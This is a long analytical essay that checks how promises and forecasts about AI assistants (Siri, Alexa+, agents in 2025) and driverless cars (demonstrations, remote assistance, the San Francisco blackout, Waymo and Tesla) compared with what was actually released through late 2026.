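In 1987 John Sculley, then Apple's chief executive, presented a short film called *Knowledge Navigator*. *Secrets of Siri*, Weber's history for the Computer History Museum, describes the plot. A climate science professor plans his day on a wireless tablet with a colour touch screen. His assistant appears on the tablet as a young man in a bow tie, who chats fluently, finishes the professor's sentences, finds a colleague for a video call and fends off calls from the professor's mother.

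The story apparently takes place in 2011, so if the film counts as a forecast, its lead time is 24 years. Sculley may have expected such machines sooner. Elmer-DeWitt (2011) writes in *Intelligent assistant deja vu* that Sculley wanted to show computers he assumed his engineers could deliver soon.

The hardware arrived on time, since Apple was selling a touch-screen tablet that made video calls by 2011. Fluent conversation took about 11 years longer. Weber credits ChatGPT and similar software with first achieving it, from 2022. Software that carries out whatever its user asks is later still, and Weber calls this general-purpose "do" engine an unfinished revolution.

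Researchers criticised the film for raising expectations that computer science might never meet. They looked right about conversation for 35 years, until computer science met the expectations for it.

Some former Apple staff tried to build the assistant much earlier. In 1990 they founded General Magic, which planned a pocket communicator whose software agents would order lunch or find the best flight. Most pen-operated devices of that period were years late, heavy, slow and expensive. The computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider, who with Robert Taylor had described a similar assistant in 1968, was more careful about dates. He thought human-level AI might take between 20 and 500 years, a range so wide that hardly any outcome could contradict it.

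### CALO and the first Siri

In 2003 DARPA, the US military's research agency, awarded the research institute SRI International $22 million for a personal assistant that could learn, according to SRI's *75 Years of Innovation*. The project, called CALO, ran until 2008. Its researchers wanted software that would organise its user's information, help prepare meetings and manage a schedule, and get better at these tasks by working with that user.

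That goal is close to the "assistant that learns the job" rung. It would be harsh to score CALO as a missed forecast, because DARPA was funding research and had not promised a product. But the goal remained out of reach for a long time. In October 2025, almost 17 years after CALO ended, Andrej Karpathy still listed memory among the things agents lacked.

SRI spun off Siri, Inc., which Apple bought in 2010. Apple put Siri into the iPhone 4S in October 2011, the year in which *Knowledge Navigator* is set. Siri could dial a number, make an appointment and handle some loosely worded requests, such as one for a good place to eat nearby. These tasks take a step or two, so Siri at best barely reached the single-errand rung. Its founders had planned an assistant that would complete purchases, such as hotel bookings, and earn a commission from the seller, but Apple built only part of that.

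The 2018 version of Siri even had trouble with a request from its founders' 2010 demonstration. Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* (2026) describes trying the same requests on that version. When the writer asked for a romantic Italian restaurant near his office, Siri always had trouble with "near my office".

### Promises from Samsung, Google and Amazon

Two of Siri's founders, Adam Cheyer and Dag Kittlaus, started Viv Labs with Chris Brigham in 2012 to build on their original vision for Siri. They sold it to Samsung in 2016, and parts of it survive in Samsung's assistant, Bixby. Weber writes that neither Samsung nor Apple took up the founders' central idea, an assistant connected to a web of services.

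Most of the dated promises from those years were for smaller features. In April 2017 Samsung said that Bixby's voice control would reach American owners of its Galaxy S8 phone later that spring. It arrived on 19 July, about four weeks after spring ended. In May 2019 Google promised a faster Google Assistant on new Pixel phones later that year, and released it on time with the Pixel 4 in October. More ambitious assistants, such as Facebook's M and Google's Duplex, reached the public as trials and demonstrations.

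In September 2023 Amazon demonstrated a conversational version of its assistant Alexa and promised American customers an early preview, without naming a month. The product that followed, Alexa+, began to reach customers 18 months later, at the end of March 2025. We cannot calculate how late it was because Amazon had not set a date.

### The Siri that Apple promised in June 2024

Apple's promise of a more personal Siri is the best documented case, because Apple described specific features and later released them under much the same description. On 10 June 2024, at its annual developers' conference, Apple (2024) announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, three of which would have greatly changed Siri.

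With *personal context*, Siri would draw on the user's own messages and emails. If asked "When is Mom's flight landing?", it would find the flight and check its live status. With *onscreen awareness*, it would act on whatever the user was looking at, for example by adding an address from a text message to the sender's contact card. Siri would also take "hundreds of new actions" in and across apps, such as sending Saturday's barbecue photos to a friend.

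Apple said that Apple Intelligence would arrive that autumn as a beta and that some features would follow "over the course of the next year". The personal Siri was one of the later features. TechRadar's *Apple officially delays the AI-infused Siri* points out that Apple never gave an exact release date for it in writing.

On 7 March 2025 Apple told John Gruber, who writes the blog Daring Fireball, that the features would "take us longer than we thought" and that it expected to release them "in the coming year". Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025) explains why the flight question is difficult. Siri has to know who Mom is, find her flight among years of messages, recognise which trip the user means and look up the right flight. A wrong answer can leave her waiting at the airport for three hours.

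The reason for the delay came out a week later. Willison (2025), in *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*, quotes Bloomberg's report that Apple's Siri chief told an internal meeting the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80 percent of the time. At that rate, about four to seven of every 20 tasks would fail.

A product can end up in that range even if each part of it works fairly well. If the flight question takes four steps and each succeeds 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed 66 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, the figure is 81 percent. These rates are illustrative because Apple has not published its rates for single steps.

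In June 2025 Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said that the work "needed more time to reach our high-quality bar", as Fortune (2025) reported. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini models. In their statement, published by Google (2026), the companies promised "a more personalized Siri coming this year".

Apple presented that product, Siri AI, on 8 June 2026. Apple (2026) again offered personal context, onscreen awareness and actions across apps. Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Siri found and played a podcast that someone had recommended in a message, an example Apple had also used in 2024. Apple released Siri AI to the public with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026.

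### How late each feature was

"Over the course of the next year", counted from 10 June 2024, most naturally means that the last feature was due by 10 June 2025. Daring Fireball reads it nearly the same way, since Apple's product year runs from one developers' conference to the next.

| Promised in June 2024 | Due | Released | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Apple Intelligence features, such as rewriting and summarising text | Autumn 2024 | 28 October 2024 | None |
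| ChatGPT within Siri | December 2024 | December 2024 | None |
| Personal context | 10 June 2025 | 14 September 2026 | 15 months |
| Onscreen awareness | 10 June 2025 | 14 September 2026 | 15 months |
| Hundreds of new actions in and across apps | 10 June 2025 | 14 September 2026, but Apple's June announcement gave no count | 15 months |

Apple released the three Siri features together, so they have the same slip. Under the more generous rule for "next year", they were due on 31 December 2025 and were eight and a half months late. Siri AI is still a beta and was at first available only in English, but this does not count against Apple because it had promised a beta in US English.

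Apple planned for 12 months and took 27, an overrun of about 125 percent. That is twice the students' overrun on their theses, but far below the overrun on Musk's December 2015 forecast, which is almost 450 percent so far.

Apple said in June that Siri AI would not initially come to iPhones and iPads in the European Union, and that it would not be available in China while Apple dealt with regulators there. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Apple has given no new date and blames EU regulators, who it says rejected every proposal it made under the bloc's competition rules for large platforms. EU iPhone owners still did not have Siri AI when Apple added five languages on 26 October, according to *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (AppleInsider, 2026). If the 2024 promise covered them, it is now almost 18 months late. Regulators can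 explain the extra delay in the EU, but not the 15-month delay in the United States.

The March 2025 statement is much harder to score, because "in the coming year" has at least three readings.

| Reading of "in the coming year" | Due | Slip |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve months from the statement | 7 March 2026 | 6 months |
| Apple's next product year, as Gruber read it | About 8 June 2026 | 3 months |
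| During 2026, as Reuters read it | 31 December 2026 | None |

Gruber (2025) thought a release of the new Siri features before the end of 2025 was possible, though he would not have bet on it. He was more confident about Apple's next software cycle, telling readers they could "bank on" the features coming then. They came one cycle later. In January 2026, Android Authority (2026) thought the new Siri could appear that spring, but it did not.

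Apple met its own 2026 deadline with three and a half months to spare. It also met the two dates it gave after presenting Siri AI, "later this year" for the public beta and October for the five languages. Developers received a test version on the day of the announcement, so outsiders could judge the product when Apple gave those dates. A reviewer for Cult of Mac (2026) tried requests like Apple's own and found that nearly all worked. By contrast, in March 2025, nine months after the first announcement, the personal Siri had not appeared in any test version Apple had given developers. Forecasters could have used the presence or absence of a test version to judge Apple's dates at the time.

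Gruber suspects that Apple announced the personal Siri early because of commercial pressure. Apple normally keeps quiet about unfinished products, and he believes it would have waited until 2025 if the industry and Wall Street had not been so excited about AI. Apple has also missed dates without that pressure. Its white iPhone 4 was ten months late, and it cancelled its AirPower charging mat 18 months after announcing it. Even if Apple had waited until 2025, it would have announced the personal Siri 15 months before the public could use it.

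### Whether 2025 was the year of agents

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they might "materially change the output of companies". Soon afterwards Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said ChatGPT would go from being very smart to doing things in the real world for its users, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, spoke of a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

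Brad Lightcap, another senior executive at OpenAI, later judged that the forecast had come true. The computer scientist Cal Newport concluded the opposite. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, he writes that the industry had expected the skill of coding agents to carry over to other work, but it did not. In one case he mentions, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

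Both verdicts are defensible, because Lightcap's fits software work and Newport's fits everyday errands. Newport accepts that coding agents had become impressive. Programmers are part of the workforce, so agents that program for companies have joined it in at least one trade. In January 2026 Karpathy wrote that agents had gone from doing about 20 percent of his coding to about 80 percent within a few weeks, and he dated the change to December 2025. Axios reported that by June 2026 Apple's own developers were using agents to write code.

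It is less clear whether agents "materially" changed what companies produced in 2025, because Altman proposed no measure. Agents had isolated successes outside programming. *As workers fear for AI job cuts* (Coacci, 2025) describes an agent at the consultancy McKinsey that cut the time for reviewing project proposals from 20 days to two, with a person checking its work. The article also cites the research firm Gartner's finding that half of the organisations planning large cuts to customer service staff by 2027 were abandoning those plans. The Information counted roughly seven kinds of office agent on sale by late 2025 and judged the promise of full autonomy unfulfilled.

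Forecasts about errands fared worse. OpenAI released agents in 2025 that could operate a web browser, so Weil was right if one successful hotel booking is enough, but wrong if users had to be able to rely on the agent, even while approving each payment. In June 2026 Federighi said it was still "very early days" for agents that carry out long tasks helpfully, and Axios found that Apple's own features were mostly for gathering information. Federighi had a reason to say this, because Apple was behind rivals that were already selling agents.

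| Forecast | Software work | Everyday errands |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: agents join the workforce in 2025 | Met | Missed |
| Altman: they materially change companies' output in 2025 | Partly met, with no agreed measure | Missed |
| Weil: ChatGPT does paperwork and books hotels in 2025 | Not covered by his examples | Met for a single errand, missed for a supervised assistant |
| Karpathy: about a decade, from October 2025 | Open, but looks too slow | Open until October 2035 |

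Altman wrote "may", so strictly speaking no outcome could have proved him wrong. The table lists his sentence as a forecast that the event would happen, because most people read it that way.

One commenter on Newport's essay had agreed with him until the release of OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on a small home computer. Another suggested that coding agents came first because programming is more structured than buying plane tickets, and because companies pay for tools that save labour. If so, agents that run errands are late partly because developers have worked on them less, and they could catch up quickly once more developers work on them.

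### Karpathy's decade

Karpathy offered his estimate to correct what he called "overpredictions going on in the industry", and proposed "the Decade of the Agent" as a more accurate name. The decade he gave for an intern-like agent ends around October 2035.

Others soon restated Karpathy's estimate of about a decade more pessimistically. The Information reported that it would be "at least a decade" before AI could meaningfully automate entire jobs, and the headline on Coacci's article was that agents would take a decade to work at all. If a competent digital intern appears in 2033, "at least a decade" will have been wrong, while Karpathy's estimate will have been about two years too late, which is close for a ten-year forecast.

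His view of coding agents became outdated much faster. In October 2025 he found them unhelpful on his unusual project, and by January they were writing most of his code. An intern also needs to remember corrections and work in unfamiliar applications, so this doesn't settle the forecast. But it is a reason to doubt that the remaining problems will take until 2035, at least for agents that write software.

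### Boris Katz and other forecasts that were too slow

For *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they’re doomed*, Knight (2019) interviewed Boris Katz, an MIT researcher whose work on language helped lead to Siri and its rivals. Katz was proud of the assistants of 2019 but also called them "so incredibly stupid". He argued that machine learning finds regularities, and because people tend to repeat the same sentences, a system can seem intelligent by counting words. He said this technology would not solve the problem of real understanding. He thought progress would require ideas from psychology and neuroscience, and perhaps machines that learn as babies do, from sight, touch and speech together.

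One of his examples can be checked. In the sentence "This book would not fit in the red box because it is too small," "it" means the box. If the last word is changed to "big", "it" means the book. Katz said that choices like this often depend on a deep understanding of the world that machines could not achieve at the time. Before the end of 2019, a system trained only on text was correctly resolving about 90 percent of a standard set of such sentences.

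Katz also discussed an early OpenAI language model, which had learned from eight million web pages to predict the next word. He found its output impressive but was not sure what anyone could learn from it. ChatGPT, released three years and eight months later, came from the same line of research. It used far more data and computing power, and was also trained on people's judgements of its answers. Fluent conversation and programs that write software did not require the new approach that Katz had thought necessary.

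Katz was right about the products of the day, however. Pixel Envy found that Siri changed little between 2018 and June 2026. He might also reply that "real understanding" is still missing, and there is no test both sides accept that would settle this. The word "doomed" came from the headline. In the interview, Katz gave no date and did not say that assistants would never become useful, so we can't calculate a slip for his view. But anyone who relied on it in 2019 would have expected too little from the next few years. Some dates in surveys of AI researchers about language and software tasks also proved too late.

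### Why assistants are harder to score than cars

A passer-by can see whether a taxi has someone in the driver's seat, and the public could see that Tesla's rides in Austin had a safety monitor. The equivalent fact about an assistant is how often it fails, which usually only its maker knows. The public learned that the personal Siri worked two-thirds to 80 percent of the time because somebody leaked an internal meeting.

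Assistants are also released in stages. Developers could use Siri AI on 8 June 2026, English-speaking customers on 14 September and French speakers on 26 October, while iPhone owners in France are still waiting. Depending on which date is used, the delay from June 2025 ranges from 12 months to almost 18 so far. Taxi services open in stages too, but each stage covers a mapped area.

The larger problem is that forecasts about assistants rarely contain a quantity. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis was poor but easy to score, because anyone could count the cars. To count the agents that have "joined the workforce", someone must first decide whether a program that drafts code for a human reviewer qualifies. Apple's "hundreds of new actions" did contain a number, but nobody can check it without a list of the actions.

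Weil could have made his forecast easier to score by saying that, by 31 December 2025, ChatGPT would book the right room, for the right nights and at the agreed price, in 90 of 100 requests chosen by an outsider. A single failure like the one with the drop-down menu would then have counted as one miss in 100, and Newport and Lightcap could have argued from the full set of results.

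## Telling a demonstration from a working service

People often predict an arrival date with confidence after a successful demonstration. A demonstration proves that a system has done something at least once, usually in conditions its makers chose. A working service has to do the same thing for any customer, on an ordinary weekday or during a power cut, at a cost its operator can afford. Five questions, asked in this order, help to judge how far a demonstrated system is from being a working service.

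1. Did somebody choose the route or task beforehand? If so, the team could rehearse it, and success there reveals little about other routes.
2. How many attempts did the team make, and did it publish the failures?
3. Who could intervene, from inside the vehicle or from elsewhere?
4. Who pays when it fails: the company, its customer or a bystander?
5. What happens when many copies run at once?

The number of attempts matters. If a system succeeds one time in five, a team that films ten independent runs has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one success it can publish. Observers can seldom answer the last two questions on the day of a demonstration, because a single car surrounded by engineers has no customers and no identical cars ready to follow it.

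### Four driving demonstrations

In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan whose software steered for 98.2 percent of the 2,849 miles. By their published figures, a person had to steer for the other 51 miles or so. They chose a route that was mostly motorway. They also worked the accelerator and brake themselves, so the van would count as Level 1 today.

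In DARPA's Urban Challenge on 3 November 2007, cars with no one inside had to drive 60 miles in under six hours while obeying traffic laws, avoiding obstacles and merging into traffic (Rinehart, 2024, *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While*). A former air force base in California stood in for a city, with professional drivers supplying the other traffic and no pedestrians. DARPA gave the teams a map of the roads in advance but withheld each car's destinations until minutes before the start, and its officials could stop any car by radio.

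Eleven cars started DARPA's 2007 Urban Challenge and six finished, with Carnegie Mellon's in first place. The MIT and Cornell cars bumped into each other, an early collision between driverless cars. The contest was better evidence than most company demonstrations because everyone could count the failures. It also showed rapid progress. In DARPA's first desert race, in 2004, none of the 15 entries finished, and the best covered only about 7 of the 142 miles.

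On 20 October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a small Google car without a steering wheel or pedals, so nobody aboard could have taken over. But Google had picked the passenger and the neighbourhood, and the car's top speed was 25 miles an hour. Google announced the ride 14 months later, when it already knew that the ride had gone well.

Tesla's video of October 2016 showed a Model X driving from a house to the company's offices. The opening caption said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, who helped make the video and still leads Tesla's AI work, described how it was made in testimony that Reuters reported in January 2023. He said that Tesla had mapped the route in 3D beforehand, that drivers had taken over during practice runs, and that a car had hit a fence while trying to park itself. He also said the video was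 meant to show what Tesla could build rather than what customers could use in 2016. Viewers could not have known any of this from the caption.

| Demonstration | Who could intervene | First comparable thing the public could use | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon, 1995 | Two researchers aboard | Tesla's motorway driver assistance, October 2015 | 20 years |
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | Officials with a radio stop | Waymo's service in Phoenix, October 2020 | 13 years |
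| Google's ride, 2015 | Nobody aboard | Waymo's service in Phoenix, October 2020 | 5 years |
| Tesla's video, 2016 | A person in the driver's seat | Waymo's service in Phoenix, October 2020 | 4 years |

These comparisons are approximate. Other carmakers sold weaker steering aids before 2015, and no public service yet carries passengers across the United States without a driver. The public could not take a ride like Mahan's in Austin until March 2025, more than nine years after his. Tesla's service took up to nine and a half years to match the company's video, and private buyers still cannot get the car Tesla seemed to promise in it. Three of the four intervals also end with the same Waymo launch, so they are not independent evidence of how long turning a demonstration into a public service takes.

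A demonstration seems to come early in development. According to a summary by Summify, one of Waymo's chief executives estimates that a working demonstration is at best 1 percent of the work and that making a product reliable takes about 15 years.

### How remote assistance works

Once nobody sits in the driver's seat, it is harder to find out who can intervene. Remote assistance generally works as follows.

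1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure, and sends a request. The person who receives it can see the car's camera feeds and sensor data, as Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, explains.
2. At Waymo, software passes the request to a free agent certified for that type of question. Agents do not watch particular cars.
3. The agent answers. An easy request may ask whether the car is empty or clean, while a harder one may need a suggested path around an obstacle.
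4. The car's software checks the suggestion against what the sensors detect, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one Waymo example, the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter the suggested path.
5. The agent returns to the pool. If nobody answers, the car should find a safe place to stop, such as off the motorway. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, makes this a safety requirement.

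Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that its remote agents answer cars' requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before the agent replies. Waymo's staff cannot drive the cars, but they have a tool to prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, which Waymo had used only in training. Tesla's staff may, as a last resort, drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, which goes beyond remote assistance in the ordinary sense.

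The companies have disclosed much less about how often people help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies Markey asked refused to say. Waymo said that requests per mile had fallen but called the figures a trade secret. A footnote in a letter from Markey's office cites a former Waymo operator who reportedly stepped in about 30 times a day, although Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles during 2020. The two figures may count different things, so they are hard to compare.

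Staffing levels put a rough limit on how much remote help each ride can get. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is 11,760 working hours a week, or at most about one minute and 46 seconds per ride, including time agents spend waiting for requests. This rules out a hidden driver for every car, but would still allow ten ten-second requests on every ride.

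The ceiling also leaves out people who help on the street. Brooks describes gig workers who earn around $20 through an app called Honk for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (March 2026) reported that a police officer had to get into a Waymo and drive it out of the way.

Specialists disagree about what this help implies for the car's level. The safety engineer Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a Waymo asking for help could be said to drop to Level 2 for some tens of seconds. Changing Lanes compares the staff to air traffic controllers. Under SAE's definitions, advice alone does not turn a Level 4 car into a Level 2 car, provided the system keeps doing the driving and can refuse bad advice. But the system may not refuse it. Federal investigators found that a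 Waymo passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker gave incorrect information.

### The San Francisco power cut

A fire at an electricity substation on 20 December 2025 cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in San Francisco. The outage presented hundreds of driverless cars with the same unusual problem on the same evening, a situation no demonstration had included.

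Waymo's software could handle a dark traffic signal by treating the junction as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the cars sometimes sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go. A Waymo director later told city supervisors that the cars had few problems early in the blackout, according to The Voice of San Francisco. As darkness fell and the outage continued, requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

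A queue can grow quickly once demand exceeds capacity, even by a little. Waymo has not published its rates, but suppose 70 agents each need 30 seconds per answer, so that together they can clear 140 requests a minute. At 130 requests a minute the wait stays short, but at 150 the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the next one waits more than two minutes for an answer. A waiting car can also block others, which may then need help too. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis had blocked other robotaxis, a jam that is hard to clear if the system treats each car as independent.

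The best public figures come from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which combines the city's records with Waymo's disclosures.

| Measure | 20 December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Waymos operating in the outage area | 829 |
| Stops longer than two minutes | 1,593 |
| Stops that ended when the car drove on | 96 percent |
| Stops that may have needed somebody to fetch the car | Up to 64 |
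| Calls from emergency dispatchers to Waymo's hotline | 31, lasting 2 hours 36 minutes in total |
| Longest time one person spent on the hotline | 53 minutes, mostly on hold |

Much of the harm fell on people who had never ordered a Waymo. Firefighters sent to the burning substation first had to move one that was blocking traffic. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo held it up, and a public transport vehicle was delayed 41 minutes. The city says most emergency calls that night were unrelated to driverless cars, and that it cannot cleanly separate the harm caused by the cars from the harm caused by the blackout.

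Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It promised to give the cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Waymo also said it had paused the service and sent its cars to park so that the streets would stay clear for emergency crews, but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the pause.

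Brooks thinks the checks looked like a debugging feature that engineers should have made unnecessary before deploying at scale. He also concludes that Waymo had too few people on duty. In his view, its plan to train more police and firefighters shifts work onto people who will be overstretched in any disaster, and an earthquake could also take down the phone network that the gig workers need. Fortune (2025) reported that Koopman blamed the failure on operational management, not software.

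Waymo and Brooks largely agree that a check that delayed one test car by a few seconds became dangerous when hundreds of cars shared the same staff. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo had accepted by a city hearing in March 2026 that it relied too much on emergency workers to move its cars. The software update may have fixed the dark signals problem, but it did not end the disruptions. KQED reports that a city supervisor was also seeking answers about a traffic breakdown on 4 July.

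### People behind the assistants: Facebook M and Google Duplex

The same questions apply to digital assistants, whose human helpers are easier to overlook. In August 2015 Facebook began testing M, an assistant in its Messenger app that could book a restaurant, buy a present or deal with a customer service department. Users chose the tasks, which made M a stronger test than a scripted demonstration. But Facebook employed people to check the software's answers and do what the software could not, as the company said from the start.

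Facebook closed M in January 2018, after offering it to only about 2,000 people in California. Wired reported an estimate from someone familiar with the project that software had never handled more than 30 percent of requests. If so, M could not have grown into a free service for Messenger's hundreds of millions of users. Even with a million users making one request a day, staff would have had to complete at least 700,000 requests daily, which at five minutes each is a full day's work for about 7,300 people. About ten years after M's launch, OpenAI's browser agents took on similar errands without such staff, though not reliably.

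Google Duplex was a narrower system that phoned businesses to make bookings. In May 2018 Google played recordings of it calling a hair salon and a restaurant. It said "um" and "mm-hmm", and neither person who answered seemed to notice that the caller was a machine. Google had chosen the recordings, so the audience could not know how many calls had gone badly. Google would not tell reporters which businesses it had called or whether it had edited the audio.

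Duplex reached the public much faster than the cars. Google began offering restaurant bookings to some Pixel phone owners in a few American cities that November, six months after the demonstration. But in May 2019, Google told The New York Times that people started about 25 percent of the calls and intervened in about 15 percent of those the software started. The software therefore handled about 64 percent of all calls alone.

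Duplex was therefore a real service, but people did a substantial part of the work. Its human callers could finish a difficult booking, so customers might never have seen the software fail. By contrast, nobody outside Apple could try the version of Siri it demonstrated in 2024. The most useful figure a company can disclose about an assistant is the share of ordinary users' own requests that it completes without an employee's help.

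### Whether driver assistance can grow into driverless operation

Millions of people drive cars with driver assistance. If makers can improve these systems until nobody needs to supervise them, private self-driving cars could spread through a software update. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) calls this route a "false summit", a point that looks like the peak until climbers reach it and see the real one still ahead.

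Waymo's main argument is that a system matures only when it has sole responsibility for the driving, because a human supervisor may handle an unusual situation before anyone learns what the software would have done. Waymo also objects to relying on cameras alone, since radar can detect objects through heavy rain or fog. It also opposes using a single neural network to turn images directly into steering commands, and runs a separate safety system that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law.

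Supervision can also fail because drivers stop paying attention. Google discovered this in 2013 when it let employees try a motorway assistance system. Cameras filmed some of them napping or putting on make-up at speed, and Google dropped the product. Better assistance can make the problem worse, because a driver who has to correct the car every 50 miles is likely to stay alert, but one who last did so a year ago may not be looking. Professionals can lose attention too. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee monitoring it was watching television on a phone, as Rinehart recounts.

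The first argument for Tesla's approach is that its many customers' cars meet strange events every day that a small test fleet might not see for years. When a driver corrects the car, that can show where the software went wrong. Customers also pay for the cars and their sensors, while Waymo has to finance its own fleet. Waymo's development also included supervised driving, with employees behind the wheel for years before it removed them.

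Tesla trains one network to go from camera images to controls, so that training can improve every stage together. Elluswamy argues that some judgements are too subtle to write as rules, such as whether to avoid a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane, or whether an animal means to cross. A network can learn them from human driving, according to Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) adds that Tesla considers separate modules for perception, prediction and planning cumbersome and limiting. The success of language models offers some support for this view, since experts such as Boris Katz had doubted that training on large amounts of data would be enough.

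If the network generalises, Tesla could enter new cities without first mapping them in detail, using cars it already makes in large numbers. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* says Tesla's fans would argue that the company is about to do this and would then quickly overtake Waymo. Electrek sees no clear evidence that this is happening.

Tesla has some evidence for its approach. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Musk praised data from drivers in which motorway miles per critical intervention had risen from 85 to 724 in about half a year. More importantly, Tesla now carries passengers without a monitor, using software that grew out of driver assistance. This route can therefore lead to driverless operation, which refutes the strongest version of Waymo's claim. Waymo's actual wording is that only a purpose-built system can get there *safely*.

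The evidence on safety is thinner. In July, Fortune (2025) described a later tracker that recorded a critical disengagement about every 340 miles on city streets and motorways combined. City streets are harder, so the lower figure does not prove that the software got worse. But at that rate, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to prevent about 35 serious errors. Volunteers collected both sets of figures, and neither covers the cars in Tesla's taxi service. Those cars had driven nearly two million miles without a monitor by the end of September, which is a small sample. By the benchmark Rinehart quotes, human drivers would have had five or six injury crashes over that distance, so luck could make a taxi fleet look much safer or more dangerous than it is.

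Waymo and Tesla both have commercial reasons for their positions. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) observes that the safety standards Waymo recommends would favour the company with the longest record. Tesla has sold driver assistance for years on the promise that it will eventually drive without supervision. In a California filing described by DSHR (2026), however, Tesla cited the San Francisco blackout as proof that its human supervision was more reliable than Waymo's driverless service. Human supervision may be more reliable in a power cut, but that argument weakens the case for removing the driver.

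The two designs are also more alike than the slogans suggest. Waymo has replaced many small models with a few large ones, while Tesla confines its driverless cars to approved areas and keeps remote staff on call. Tesla could test the "false summit" claim by publishing crashes and requests for help per driverless mile, then opening a large area of a new city without first running supervised cars there. If the rates were no worse there, the miles its customers have supervised would have prepared the system to drive without supervision.

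## Checking what runs without a driver in late 2026

In early December 2026, at least six companies carry passengers in cars with no employee aboard. Waymo, Tesla and Zoox do so in the United States. The Chinese companies Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide do most of their business in China. A few other companies run driverless trucks. Each company chooses which figures to publish, so the table below mixes miles, rides and vehicle counts. The figures for the Chinese companies and for trucks are about a year old.

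| Service | Where it runs without an employee aboard | Size | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 13 or 15 US metropolitan areas, depending on the count | 3,871 cars in June 2026, over 500,000 rides a week | No motorways since November 2026, no regular snow |
| Tesla | Eight markets in Texas and Florida | 558,000 miles in its best week up to late October 2026 | Small areas in Florida |
| Zoox | Las Vegas and San Francisco | No regular mileage reports | Small areas |
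| Baidu's Apollo Go | Wuhan and other cities | Over 250,000 driverless rides in a week of October 2025 | Approved districts |
| Pony.ai | Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen | 961 cars in November 2025 | Approved districts |
| WeRide | Abu Dhabi and parts of Chinese cities | About 750 taxis in late 2025, some with staff aboard | Approved districts |
| Aurora's trucks | Motorway routes in Texas | 100,000 driverless miles by October 2025 | Fixed routes between depots |

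### Waymo, Tesla and Zoox

Waymo is by far the largest American service, but sources disagree on how many cities it serves. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts 15 metropolitan areas. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counts 13. They may differ on whether to include places where only employees can ride. In July Waymo was about to start driverless trips for employees in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, with the public to follow. Dallas and Houston had driverless rides from February, but only for people on a waiting list. They did not meet the "any adult" condition of the city-service rung until August, when Waymo opened the rides to everyone.

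Denver is the only Waymo city with appreciable snowfall. Heavy rain has also caused problems. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety agency, describes a fault that could make a Waymo on a faster road slow down but not stop when it detected a flooded lane it might not be able to cross.

Tesla's driverless service is much younger and growing faster. It covers Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. Since 12 November it has run day and night in all eight cities. Its service areas range from 24 square miles in Tampa to 690 in Austin. In the San Francisco Bay Area, every Tesla taxi still has a driver.

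It is hard to tell how many of these Teslas are in service. On 4 December, Texas's register of driverless vehicles listed 1,958 of them, up from about 420 three months earlier, and 1,224 were Cybercabs. But the register lists cars that Tesla may deploy, whether or not they carry passengers. Robotaxi Tracker, a volunteer project, counts cars that riders have encountered, and at one point in 2026 it had found 28 active driverless Teslas in six markets. According to The Next Web's *Tesla's Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*, the project's compiler, who had spent that summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team, then revised his sources and found nearly twice as many in Austin alone.

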